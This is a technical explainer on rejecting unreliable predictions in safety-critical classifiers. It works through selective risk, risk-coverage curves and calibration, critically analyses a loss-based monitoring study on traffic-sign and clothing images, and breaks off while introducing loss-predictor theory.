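# Loss-based monitoring and the rejection of unreliable predictions in safety-critical machine learning

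## What does it mean for a model to reject a prediction?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Ordinary classifiers return a class for every input, even when that class is probably wrong. Where a wrong answer can hurt someone, as in medical diagnosis or automated driving, engineers can add a monitor, a component that decides at runtime whether the rest of the system may use each prediction. The system acts on the predictions the monitor accepts and sends the rejected cases to a person or a backup system. Researchers call this arrangement selective classification, selective prediction or classification with a reject option. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to deep networks and put its age at sixty years.

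Monitors differ mainly in the signal they use to estimate which predictions are wrong. In loss-based monitoring, this signal comes from the loss, which measures the model's error on a labelled example during training.

### Probabilities and losses

Take a model that must name the traffic sign in a camera image. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, trained one on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of about 52,000 images from video sequences, covering 43 kinds of sign. In a monitored system this is the base model, the trained model whose predictions the monitor checks. For each image it computes one raw score $z_i$ per class. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

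$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 km/h, and the raw scores for one image are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability, the 30 km/h limit.

In training, every image carries its correct label, so the training program can compare the probabilities with the truth. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss. When exactly one class is correct, it reduces to

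$$L = -\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the true class probability, the probability that the base model gives to the correct class. If the sign really is a 30 limit, the loss is 0.41. If it is a 50 limit the loss is 1.41, and if it is an 80 limit, 2.41. The relation also runs backwards, $p_c = e^{-L}$, so anyone who has the loss has the true class probability too.

The loss differs between mistakes that an error count treats the same. If the model had put 0.98 on the 30 limit and only 0.01 on the true class, the loss would have been 4.61. This is a high-confidence error, a wrong prediction to which the base model gives a high probability. Such errors worry safety engineers most, since nothing in the output looks suspicious. When the loss is below 0.69, which is minus the logarithm of one half, the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. Above 0.69, the loss alone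 does not determine whether the prediction was right. If the true class has a probability of 0.4, the prediction is right when two other classes have 0.3 each, but wrong when a single other class has 0.6.

On the road, the base model outputs 43 class probabilities for each camera image, but the loss $-\ln p_c$ cannot be computed because the true class $c$ is unknown. A monitor therefore has to estimate how likely the prediction is to be wrong from the information available at runtime. The simplest estimate is the highest softmax probability, and a confidence threshold rejects every prediction for which it is too low. Loss-based monitoring instead trains a second model on the base model's losses on labelled examples.

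### A prediction function and a rule for accepting

Geifman and El-Yaniv define a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. The prediction function $f$ is the base model, and the selection function $g$ returns 1 or 0 for each input $x$. When $g(x) = 1$, the monitor accepts the prediction and the system uses the class $f(x)$. When $g(x) = 0$, the monitor rejects the prediction and the system gets no class for that input.

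In most systems, $g$ has two parts: a rejection score that ranks inputs from most to least trustworthy, and a threshold that determines which of them are rejected. If a poor score mixes correct and incorrect predictions in the ranking, no threshold can separate them.

The definition does not specify what information $g$ may use. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) describes rejectors that use only the input and filter it before the base model runs. These work with any base model, but they often reject less well because they cannot use information about that model's mistakes. Other rejectors use the base model's output or internal state. A third design builds prediction and rejection into one model and trains them together, which can improve both but cannot be used to add a monitor to a finished product.

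The definition also doesn't specify what happens after a rejection, which depends on the fallback. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagined a driving network that disengages and alerts the human driver. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues describe a software envelope around the AI component. When the envelope detects a fault, it isolates the component and switches to a verified safety path. Rejection can also be milder. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns the identification of molecules from mass spectra, a rejected match is kept as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine.

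### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A base model can make mistakes even on inputs that closely resemble its training data. For example, a speed-limit sign may be half in shadow, or a 30 and an 80 may look the same at 15 pixels across. Hendrickx and colleagues call rejecting such cases ambiguity rejection. They point out that more training data may not help, because the image may lack the necessary information or the model type may be too simple to draw the right boundary.

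Other errors arise because the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the base model's training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes covariate shift from new-class shift. Under covariate shift, the input still belongs to a known class but looks different, like a familiar sign seen through a new camera or under snow. Under new-class shift, it belongs to none of the known classes. A classifier whose only classes are 43 German signs must misclassify a foreign sign that is not among them, whatever probability it reports.

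So an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong prediction. The base model may read the snow-covered sign correctly, in which case rejecting its prediction loses a correct answer and prevents no error. It may also misread a sign of a familiar kind. Jaeger and colleagues criticise much OOD research because its tests measure how well a score detects unusual inputs, while the stated purpose is to catch the classifier's mistakes.

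### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

Suppose a base model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 familiar images. A monitor gives each image one of three scores, and the images are grouped by score. The most trusted group has 700 images, of which 14 are misclassified. The middle group has 200, with 26 misclassified, and the least trusted has 100, with 60 misclassified.

If the monitor rejects only the worst group, 900 predictions remain. Coverage, the share of inputs whose predictions the monitor accepts, is 90%. Of those 900 predictions, 40 are wrong, so the selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 4.4%. If the monitor rejects the worst two groups, coverage falls to 70% and 14 of the 700 remaining predictions are wrong, a selective risk of 2.0%.

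Selective risk has a moving denominator, which makes it awkward for describing a whole system. Henne and colleagues therefore count against all inputs. Their remaining error rate is the number of accepted wrong predictions divided by all 1,000 cases, and their remaining accuracy rate is the same for accepted correct predictions. As Scholz and colleagues note, the measures are tied together:

$$\text{remaining error rate} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}$$

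$$\text{remaining accuracy rate} = \text{coverage} - \text{remaining error rate}$$

The last column of the table counts false rejections, predictions that the monitor threw out although they were correct.

| Rule | Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Remaining error rate | Remaining accuracy rate | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
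| Reject the worst 100 | 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 86.0% | 40 |
| Reject the worst 300 | 70% | 14 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 68.6% | 214 |
| Reject 300 at random (average) | 70% | 70 | 10.0% | 7.0% | 63.0% | 270 |

The appropriate error measure depends on whose risk is being assessed. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give the example of a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. The relevant measure for that patient is the selective risk, the probability of an error given acceptance. Someone responsible for all patients needs the remaining error rate, which is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted, and which Traub and colleagues call generalized risk. Neither measure is sufficient on its own. For example, a monitor that rejects everything has a remaining error rate of zero but,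 as Henne and colleagues observe, leaves the system permanently in fallback mode.

As more groups are rejected, the number of correct answers lost per error caught also rises. Rejecting the worst group removes 60 errors and 40 correct answers. Rejecting the middle group as well removes another 26 errors and 174 correct answers, about ten times as many correct answers per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are compared with rejections.

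The bottom row of the table shows that rejection can lower the remaining error rate without making the accepted predictions more reliable. A monitor that discards 300 of the 1,000 predictions at random removes, on average, 30 of the 100 errors and 270 of the 900 correct predictions. The remaining error rate falls from 10% to 7%, but the selective risk stays at 10%, with 70 errors in 700 accepted predictions. In general, a random rule with coverage $c$ on a base model with error rate $r$ gives a remaining error rate of $cr$ and a selective risk of $r$.

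A useful monitor must do better than rejecting predictions at random. Scholz and colleagues require the remaining error rate to shrink by a larger fraction than the remaining accuracy rate. Rejecting the worst 300 of the 1,000 cases easily meets this condition, since it cuts the error rate by 86% and the accuracy rate by 24%. The condition is equivalent to a selective risk below $r$, the error rate before any rejection. This is easy to achieve, and on a small test set it can happen by luck. Rejecting 300 of these cases at random leaves 70 errors, give or take about four, so a selective risk of 9.5% would be weak evidence that a monitor works.

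### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold yields one pair of coverage and selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots all the pairs, with coverage on the horizontal axis. In the example, risk is 10% at 100% coverage. It falls steeply to 4.4% at 90% coverage and more gently to 2.0% at 70%. Below 70% coverage, risk stays at 2.0% because the score does not distinguish among the 700 most trusted images, so discarding more of them is random rejection. Rejecting images at random from the start would give a horizontal line at 10%. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors last, so its curve would stay at zero up to 90% coverage and then climb to 10%.

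Real curves have a similar shape. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots one for a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, using the highest softmax probability as the confidence score. The network erred on about 29% of the 10,000 test images, but on only about 6% of the half with the highest confidence. That is a large gain, though a perfect confidence score would have reduced the risk to zero at about 71% coverage.

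The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate among accepted predictions. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the highest softmax probability with a score based on how much the output varies when the network is run repeatedly with random units switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the variation score.

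To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. With $N$ test cases ordered from most to least trusted, and $R_k$ the selective risk among the first $k$,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

A lower AURC is better. Tied scores need a convention because the order within a tied group is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026) takes the expected risk under a random order within each group, which gives the example an AURC of 0.028. Random rejection would give 0.10, the base error rate $r$. A perfect ordering would give about 0.005, using Geifman and colleagues' formula $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. The choice of convention can change the result considerably. Jaeger and colleagues found an existing implementation in which the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage that any threshold could reach. In the example, that would remove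 the flat stretch and halve the AURC to 0.014 without changing any predictions.

AURC also gives more weight to confident errors. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem et al., 2024) shows that AURC equals an average loss in which each case has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with equal or lower confidence. An error at the median confidence has weight 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has weight 4.6. Although this weighting may appeal to a safety engineer, Traub and colleagues consider it a flaw because a few confident errors can dominate the result and a better ranking can have a worse AURC. They propose averaging the remaining error rate over all coverages instead. In their benchmark of 13 scores on six datasets, doing so changed the order of the methods on five.

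Either average is a rough guide for a system with a known use. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Operators of a traffic-sign reader don't pick coverage at random, so the part of the curve that matters to them is near the intended coverage.

### Calibration

All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration concerns their values. A base model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that predictions with a stated probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the networks of that period poorly calibrated, and later work confirmed a pattern of overconfidence. This pattern may not last, as *Beyond Overconfidence*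 (2025) reports that more recent models tend to be underconfident on familiar data.

Jaeger and colleagues stress that calibration and ranking are independent. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the score is the base model's highest softmax probability. The model would be calibrated if it gave 0.98, 0.87 and 0.40 to the three groups. If it gave 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 instead, it would be badly overconfident, but the groups would stay in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve would be the same. A model that gave 0.90 to all 1,000 images would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which to reject. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that standard recalibration, which stretches or squeezes the probabilities, does little for rejection because it rarely changes how cases are ranked.

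Good calibration also does not remove high-confidence errors. In the calibrated version of the example, the model is still wrong on 14 of the 700 images with a confidence of 0.98. A confidence threshold at or below 0.98 accepts all 14, and a higher one rejects every image in the set.

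## How is a monitor trained on a model's loss, and how well did it work?

Scholz and colleagues, at TU Dresden and the chip maker Infineon, proposed loss-based monitoring in 2022 to catch the high-confidence errors that a confidence threshold accepts. They tested it on images of traffic signs and clothing.

### The case for targeting high-confidence errors

The same mistake can be harmless or fatal depending on the probability the model assigns to it. Henne and colleagues give the example of a driving system that classifies a pedestrian as a static object. The fallback starts, and the car can still avoid a collision, only if that probability is low. Shin and Kim (2026) make the same point about image classifiers generally in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, noting that deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors pass unnoticed to the next step.

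In some systems almost every error is of this kind. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's confidence, which it stated in words, averaged about 99%. That confidence ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 52 to 53% of the time, where 50% is chance, so no threshold on it could reject many wrong answers without also rejecting many correct ones.

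Scholz and colleagues also criticize much of the research on rejection for reporting a lower error rate without showing which errors rejection removed. If they were mostly low-confidence errors, the gain matters little for safety, since a careful engineer would not have acted on those predictions anyway.

This argument assumes that the system already rejects low-confidence predictions. A monitor then adds safety only by catching high-confidence errors, so a test of the monitor should count how many of these it catches.

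### From losses to labels

The method has five steps.

1. Train the base model on most of the labelled data and set the rest aside.
2. Run the base model on the images set aside and compute its cross-entropy loss on each.
3. Choose a loss threshold $t$. Label an image "positive" if its loss exceeds $t$ and "negative" if it does not. These two labels replace the original classes.
4. Train a second network, the monitor, to predict the new labels from the images.
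5. Place the monitor in front of the base model. It rejects the images it classifies as positive and passes on the others.

Step 2 must use images that the base model was not trained on. Training pushes the loss on the training images towards zero, so a model can look nearly faultless on them and still have weaknesses that show up on other data.

The monitor outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a second threshold, $d$, determines whether the image is rejected. Engineers apply the first threshold, $t$, to the base model's loss when they prepare the monitor's training data, so changing $t$ means relabelling the images and training a new monitor. They apply $d$ to the monitor's output at runtime and can change it at any time. Raising $d$ makes the monitor reject fewer images, whereas raising a confidence threshold leads to more rejections.

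At runtime the monitor receives only the image. Unlike a plain input filter, it is trained on labels derived from a particular base model, so base models with different weaknesses would produce different monitors. But it does not use the base model's class probabilities, which require no extra computation and, as the results below show, are highly informative.

Because the monitor is a separate network, the base model's developers only need to supply output probabilities on labelled data. Training the monitor separately also suits teams that start from an open-source model, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes, and it lets safety experts contribute alongside data scientists.

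The labels in step 3 discard a lot of information. With $t = 0.1$, an image with a loss of 0.11 and one with a loss of 6 get the same label, even though the base model classified the first image correctly and gave the second image's true class a probability of only 0.002. Other methods, such as ConfidNet, avoid this by training the second model to predict a continuous value.

### Where correct and wrong predictions overlap

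Ideally, $t$ would separate wrong predictions from correct ones. Two bounds show how close it can come.

A true class probability $p_c$ above one half guarantees a correct prediction, so for a wrong one:

$$L_{\text{wrong}} > -\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

If a prediction is correct, $p_c$ is the largest of $n$ probabilities that add up to 1. It is therefore at least $1/n$, and it equals $1/n$ only when all classes are tied:

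$$L_{\text{correct}} \le -\ln \tfrac{1}{n} = \ln n$$

With two classes, the upper bound on the loss of a correct prediction and the lower bound on the loss of a wrong one meet at $\ln 2$, so the loss separates correct from wrong predictions perfectly. With more classes the two ranges overlap, because the upper bound for a correct prediction rises to 2.30 for ten classes and 3.76 for the 43 traffic signs. The measured losses overlapped in part of this range. On the traffic signs, Scholz and colleagues found a lowest loss of 0.699 among wrong predictions and a highest loss of 1.757 among correct ones. On the clothing pictures, they found 0.696 and 1.353.

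Any $t$ below 0.693 labels every wrong prediction positive, along with any correct prediction whose true class probability is below $e^{-t}$. Lowering $t$ labels more correct predictions positive, so in theory the best choice is just under 0.693.

In practice, monitors trained with $t = 0.6$ did not learn to separate the two groups properly, and Scholz and colleagues concluded that $t$ must be low enough to give the monitor sufficient positive examples. They set aside 7,840 traffic-sign images. If the base model misclassified 9.5% of these, as it did on the test set, there would have been roughly 750 errors across 43 classes. With $t$ near 0.693, the positive group would have been only slightly larger, so a monitor that labelled every image negative would have been right about 90% of the time.

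So they lowered $t$ to 0.1 for the clothing, which corresponds to a true class probability of 0.905, and to 0.005 for the traffic signs, which corresponds to 0.995. At the lower setting, an image counts as positive even when the base model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The monitor therefore learns to recognise images on which the base model is less than almost certain of the right answer, and the base model may classify most of these images correctly.

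Of the 10,000 clothing test images, 3,153 had a loss above 0.1, but the base model misclassified only 1,196 of them. A perfectly trained monitor would have rejected the other 1,957 predictions, 62% of the 3,153, even though they were correct.

### The experiments

Both experiments used small networks. For the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), the base model and the monitor were each a LeNet-5, a convolutional design from the 1990s, with 85,000 parameters. The team resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and did not correct for uneven class sizes, although some signs are almost ten times as common as others. They set aside 20% of the training data for the monitor.

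The second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, contains small grey-scale pictures of clothing in ten classes, such as coats, shirts and sneakers. The base model had one hidden layer of 128 units and about 100,000 parameters. The monitor was smaller, with two hidden layers of 32 units and 26,000 parameters, and it learned from 10,000 images, 17% of the training data.

A validation set determined when to stop training the monitor and which $t$ to use. The final comparison used the official test sets of 12,630 traffic sign images and 10,000 clothing images. Without rejection, the base models misclassified 9.52% of the sign images and 11.96% of the clothing images.

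Scholz and colleagues compared each monitor, at $d = 0.5$, with a confidence threshold on the same base model. They picked thresholds of 0.8 for the signs and 0.9 for the clothing because these gave similar remaining error rates. The first four rows of the table are their results, and the last four are calculated from them.

| | GTSRB: monitor | GTSRB: confidence threshold | Fashion-MNIST: monitor | Fashion-MNIST: confidence threshold |
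|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error rate | 2.11% | 2.29% | 2.08% | 1.94% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 53.21% | 82.87% | 60.83% | 68.98% |
| Inputs rejected | 44.69% | 14.81% | 37.09% | 29.04% |
| Errors caught | 77.87% | 75.95% | 82.61% | 83.77% |
| Selective risk | 3.8% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Share of rejections that were errors | 17% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| Correct predictions lost per error caught | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
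| Remaining error rate if as many inputs were rejected at random | 5.3% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

The monitors beat random rejection. On the traffic signs, the monitor rejected 44.69% of the images and had a remaining error rate of 2.11%, whereas rejecting the same share at random would have left 5.3%. It also met the team's condition for a useful monitor, since it cut the remaining error rate by 78% but the remaining accuracy rate by only 41%.

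The confidence threshold did much better than the monitor. It rejected a third as many sign images and left almost the same remaining error rate. About half of its rejections were real errors, compared with one in six for the monitor. The monitor discarded roughly 4,700 correct predictions, and the threshold discarded about 960. The monitor let through 23 fewer errors out of 12,630 images, but the dataset contains 30 images of each physical sign, so a single unusual sign could account for that difference.

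The predictions that the monitor accepted were also less reliable than those accepted by the confidence threshold, with a selective risk of 3.8% against 2.7%. The comparison is fair to the monitor even though the two methods have different coverage. If engineers kept the confidence threshold and discarded accepted predictions at random until they had rejected 44.69% of the images, as the monitor did, their remaining error rate would fall to about 1.5%, still below the monitor's 2.11%.

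On Fashion-MNIST the gap was smaller, but the threshold did better on every measure. It rejected fewer images, kept more correct predictions and let through fewer errors (194 against 208).

On Fashion-MNIST, the monitor rejected 2,721 correct predictions. Of these, 1,683 had a loss above 0.1, so the monitor was rejecting them as it had been trained to. The other 1,038 had a low loss, and the monitor rejected them by mistake. Among the high-loss images, it rejected 83% of the wrong predictions and 86% of the correct ones, so it had learned to recognise images with a high loss but could not tell which of those predictions were wrong.

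### An order of magnitude?

In their abstract, Scholz and colleagues report that the error rate improved by up to a factor of ten. At the settings in the table, the remaining error rate fell by a factor of 4.5 on the traffic signs and 5.7 on the clothing. Selective risk, which is a better measure of how reliable an accepted prediction is, fell by factors of 2.5 and 3.6.

The larger figure may refer to stricter settings. The team plotted results for a range of values of $d$, and a lower $d$ rejects more images and leaves fewer errors. A tenfold cut would leave an error rate of about 0.95% on the signs and 1.2% on the clothing, but the team does not state how many correct predictions would still be accepted. Without that number the claim means little, because discarding 90% of all images at random would also cut the number of errors tenfold.

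### Did the monitor catch the errors that matter?

Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence threshold keeps more of the correct predictions than the monitor does. They reply that the monitor catches errors across the whole range of output probabilities, including high-confidence errors that the threshold must accept. They argue that even if both methods remove a similar number of errors, there is an important difference between them if the threshold removes only errors that nobody would have acted on.

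The evidence is a pair of graphs that plot the errors caught against the base model's output probability. The monitor's curve keeps rising to the highest probabilities, whereas the threshold's curve flattens at 0.8 or 0.9. The results table marks whether each method caught high-probability errors, with a tick for the monitor and a cross for the threshold. The paper does not report how many of these errors either method caught.

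The published rates do allow some limits on that count. On the traffic signs, the confidence threshold left about 289 errors, and these are all the errors to which the base model gave a probability of 0.8 or more. The monitor left about 266 errors of any probability. Let $h$ be the number of high-confidence errors that it caught and $m$ the number of lower-confidence errors that it missed. Then

$$266 = (289 - h) + m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = m + 23$$

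The monitor therefore caught at least 23 high-confidence errors, which supports the tick. For each further high-confidence error it caught, it missed a lower-confidence error that the threshold would have stopped. On Fashion-MNIST the same calculation gives $h = m - 14$, so the monitor missed 14 more low-confidence errors than it caught high-confidence ones. That could still be worthwhile if high-confidence errors are much more dangerous. But it would be odd to use the monitor alone and let the low-confidence errors through when the base model's own output already marks them as doubtful.

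Catching some high-confidence errors is also weak evidence that a monitor works. A monitor that rejected 45% of the images at random would catch about 45% of those errors. Its curve would keep rising in the same way, and it would receive the same tick. To do better than chance, the monitor has to reject a larger share of the high-confidence errors than of the high-confidence correct predictions.

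The monitor discarded 37.27% of all traffic-sign images even though the base model had classified them correctly. Only 7.61% of all images were correct predictions with a probability below 0.8, so at least 29.66% of all images must have been discarded despite a correct prediction with a probability of 0.8 or more. That is about 3,700 images, or at least 36% of all the high-confidence correct predictions. To do better than chance among high-confidence predictions, the monitor would have had to catch more than about 100 of the 289 errors. The published figures don't show whether it did. Even if it had caught all 289, it would have discarded about 13 high-confidence correct predictions for each error caught.

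The trade-off was better on Fashion-MNIST. The monitor rejected at least 12% of the correct predictions that had a probability of 0.9 or more, which is at least four correct predictions for every high-confidence error it could have caught.

In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect failures that a model's own confidence misses. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of VGGT, a model that works out camera positions from photographs, to predict which pairs of photographs VGGT would get badly wrong. They then considered only the half of the pairs on which VGGT was most confident, where it still failed on 12.2%. Within that half, the classifier ranked a random failure as less trustworthy than a random success 90.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for VGGT's own confidence. Because this test excludes the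 low-confidence cases, a monitor can't score well merely by repeating the model's confidence. The result comes from a different task and a classifier with access to the model's internals, so it doesn't tell us how the traffic-sign monitor would have scored.

Engineers could also use both signals, which Scholz and colleagues did not test. The simplest rule would reject an image if either the monitor or the confidence threshold did. On the traffic signs, this would remove all the low-confidence errors and whatever high-confidence errors the monitor catches, but the system would reject at least 45% of its inputs. A less drastic option is to blend the two scores into one, with most of the weight on confidence. Shin and Kim blended confidence with a score that measures how unusual an image's internal features are for the predicted class. They tested the blend on 385 combinations of network and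 altered or unusual test images, and it ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of them. The gains were mostly small, and smallest where confidence already ranked errors well. On their strongest main network, the chance of ranking a correct prediction above a wrong one rose only from 85.4% to 85.5%.

### Rejections fall on some classes more than others

The averages hide large differences between classes. On Fashion-MNIST, three quarters of all rejections came from T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, four classes that resemble one another. The base model was also least accurate on these classes, which Scholz and colleagues take as evidence that the monitor found real weak points.

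For coats, however, rejection did not make the accepted predictions more accurate. The monitor rejected 889 of the 1,000 coats. Of the 111 it accepted, the base model misclassified 32, mostly as pullovers. The error rate among accepted coats was 28.8%, against 25.8% for all coats before rejection, though with only 111 images the rise could be chance. Accepted errors still fell from 25.8% to 3.2% of all coats, because the monitor rejected most of the coats. A designer who looked only at this remaining error rate would mistake the result for a success.

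On the traffic signs, the monitor rejected every image of three rare classes, each making up less than 1% of the images. A car with this monitor would never get an automatic reading of those signs, however clear the view. Scholz and colleagues suggest that balancing the training data might solve the problem, but they deliberately left the data unbalanced.

The error rate also rose for some signs. Scholz and colleagues report one such class in their results but mention two in their discussion, both danger signs. The base model had read these signs fairly well, and the researchers have no explanation for the change. Confusion between different speed limits, another likely source of dangerous mistakes, decreased only a little.

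### What the data set aside would have bought

These experiments trained the monitor on images that could otherwise have been used to train the base model. A base model trained on all the data might have made fewer errors to begin with. Scholz and colleagues raise this objection and reply that a network as small as their clothing classifier could not have come near the best published error rate on Fashion-MNIST, 3.09%, which was achieved by a network with 3.2 million parameters.

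That answer does not address the comparison with the confidence threshold. A threshold needs no second training set, only some labelled data to choose its value, so engineers who used one could train the base model on nearly all the images. The experiments tested the threshold on the base model trained on the reduced data, so the results may understate how well it can work. They did not include a control that applied a confidence threshold to a base model trained on the full data.

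For traffic signs, a better base model would have helped far more than either kind of rejection. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a competition on the same 12,630 test images. Human test subjects averaged 98.84% accuracy, a committee of neural networks reached 99.46%, and a linear classifier using hand-designed image features reached 95.68%. The linear classifier gave an answer for every image, and its 4.3% error rate was close to the monitored network's 3.8% on the 55% of images it accepted. Scholz and colleagues mention other work in which LeNet itself got below 1% error with an enhanced design and better-prepared data. They left out such preparation to avoid biasing the test.

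A weak base model is acceptable for comparing two rejection methods, but it makes the monitor easier to train than it would be in a serious product. A base model as good as the winning committee would make only about 42 errors on 7,840 images, so engineers would have to collect far more labelled data or set $t$ so low that nearly the whole positive group was correct predictions.

Small networks may also have favoured the confidence threshold. Henne and colleagues found softmax probabilities surprisingly useful on these same traffic signs, which they attributed to the small size of their network. When they compared it with a much larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes, the larger network's probabilities were far less useful for reducing the remaining error rate. A monitor might therefore perform better relative to the confidence threshold when the base model is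 large.

The way the team divided the traffic-sign data could also have affected the monitor. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 images of each physical sign as the camera car drove past, and they warn that a split is only independent if it keeps all 30 together. Scholz and colleagues do not describe how they chose the 20% they set aside for the monitor. If they drew individual images at random, nearly every sign in that 20% would also have appeared in the base model's training data. The base model's losses would then have been lower than on new signs, leaving the monitor fewer errors to learn from. The reported results would still stand because the official test set keeps its signs separate, but keeping each sign's images together might have produced a better monitor.

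Both test sets contain the same sort of images as the training data. Scholz and colleagues did not test the monitor on out-of-distribution inputs such as foreign signs, snow or images from a different camera, and they treat detecting such inputs as a separate problem. The monitor is a neural network trained on familiar images, and its training does not determine whether it will accept or reject an unfamiliar one. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes Infineon's later work on motor control, which used dedicated detectors for unfamiliar inputs instead of a loss-based monitor.

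## What can a loss predictor know that the model's own confidence misses?

In tests on traffic signs and clothing, a plain confidence threshold did better than a monitor trained on the base model's losses. Those tests used small networks and one monitor design, so the result doesn't settle whether a monitor can find mistakes that the base model's own probabilities don't reveal. In theory it can, if the base model gives the same confidence to groups of inputs with different error rates and the monitor can tell those groups apart.

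### The best possible score

For an input $x$, let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the base model's prediction, averaged over the labels that inputs exactly like $x$ can have:

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(Y, f(x)) \mid X = x\,]$$

Suppose a monitor must accept a fixed share of all inputs, and its risk is the average loss of the predictions it accepts. If it accepts one input and rejects another with a lower $r(x)$, swapping the two lowers the average. The best monitor therefore accepts the inputs with the lowest $r(x)$, whatever share it must accept. No rejection score can beat $r(x)$, though any score that ranks the inputs in the same order does equally well.

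*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that three goals lead to the same strategy. A designer can set a fixed penalty for each rejection (as in Chow's rule), maximise coverage under a limit on selective risk, or minimise selective risk at a guaranteed coverage. The paper also gives two algorithms that learn a suitable score from labelled examples for any base model, and proves that both would find the right score given unlimited data.

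If every error counts the same, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Under this 0-1 loss, $r(x)$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

Ranking predictions by expected cross-entropy can give a different order from ranking them by probability of error. For example, a base model with two classes might give one prediction a probability of 0.99 but be right on only 85% of such inputs, and give another 0.60 and be right on 80% of such inputs. The expected cross-entropy is 0.70 for the first prediction and 0.59 for the second, so a perfect predictor of cross-entropy would reject the first one sooner, although it is less likely to be wrong. That order makes sense if later components use the probability and a confident error does more harm. If they use only the predicted class, as in the traffic-sign system, the monitor should predict the 0-1 loss.

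### Equal confidence, unequal risk

If the base model's probabilities matched the true class probabilities for every input, its highest probability would equal $1 - r(x)$ under the 0-1 loss. No second model given the same input could then be a better monitor than a confidence threshold.

Ordinary calibration is a much weaker condition because it averages over all inputs with the same confidence. Suppose a base model is 95% confident on each of 600 images and is right on 570 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. It makes 5 errors on the 500 images taken in daylight and 25 on the 100 taken at dusk. Its accuracy is therefore 99% in daylight and 75% at dusk, and its underconfidence in daylight cancels out its overconfidence at dusk.

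A monitor that can recognise dusk removes 25 of the 30 errors by rejecting 100 images. This lowers the selective risk from 5% to 1% and discards three correct predictions for each error caught. Confidence is the same for all 600 images, so a rule based on it can only reject 100 of them at random. On average, this catches 5 errors, discards 19 correct predictions for each, and leaves the selective risk at 5%. Even an imperfect monitor that rejected 80 dusk images and 20 daylight images would catch about 20 errors.

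Engineers who have found such a group can also correct the probabilities, replacing 0.95 with 0.99 for daylight images and 0.75 for dusk images. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would then reject the same 100 images as the monitor. The predicted classes don't change, so the model still makes the 25 dusk errors, but the threshold would reject them without a separate monitor.

### Loss prediction and multicalibration

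In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general theorem. In their setting, there are two classes, 0 and 1, and $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to class 1.

A loss predictor is a second model that estimates the base model's loss on each input. It is compared with the self-entropy predictor, which is the loss the base model would incur on average if its own probabilities were correct. For the squared loss, $(y-p)^2$, the self-entropy predictor is $p(1-p)$. The loss predictor's advantage is the mean squared error of the self-entropy predictor minus that of the loss predictor, so a positive advantage means that the loss predictor estimates the losses better.

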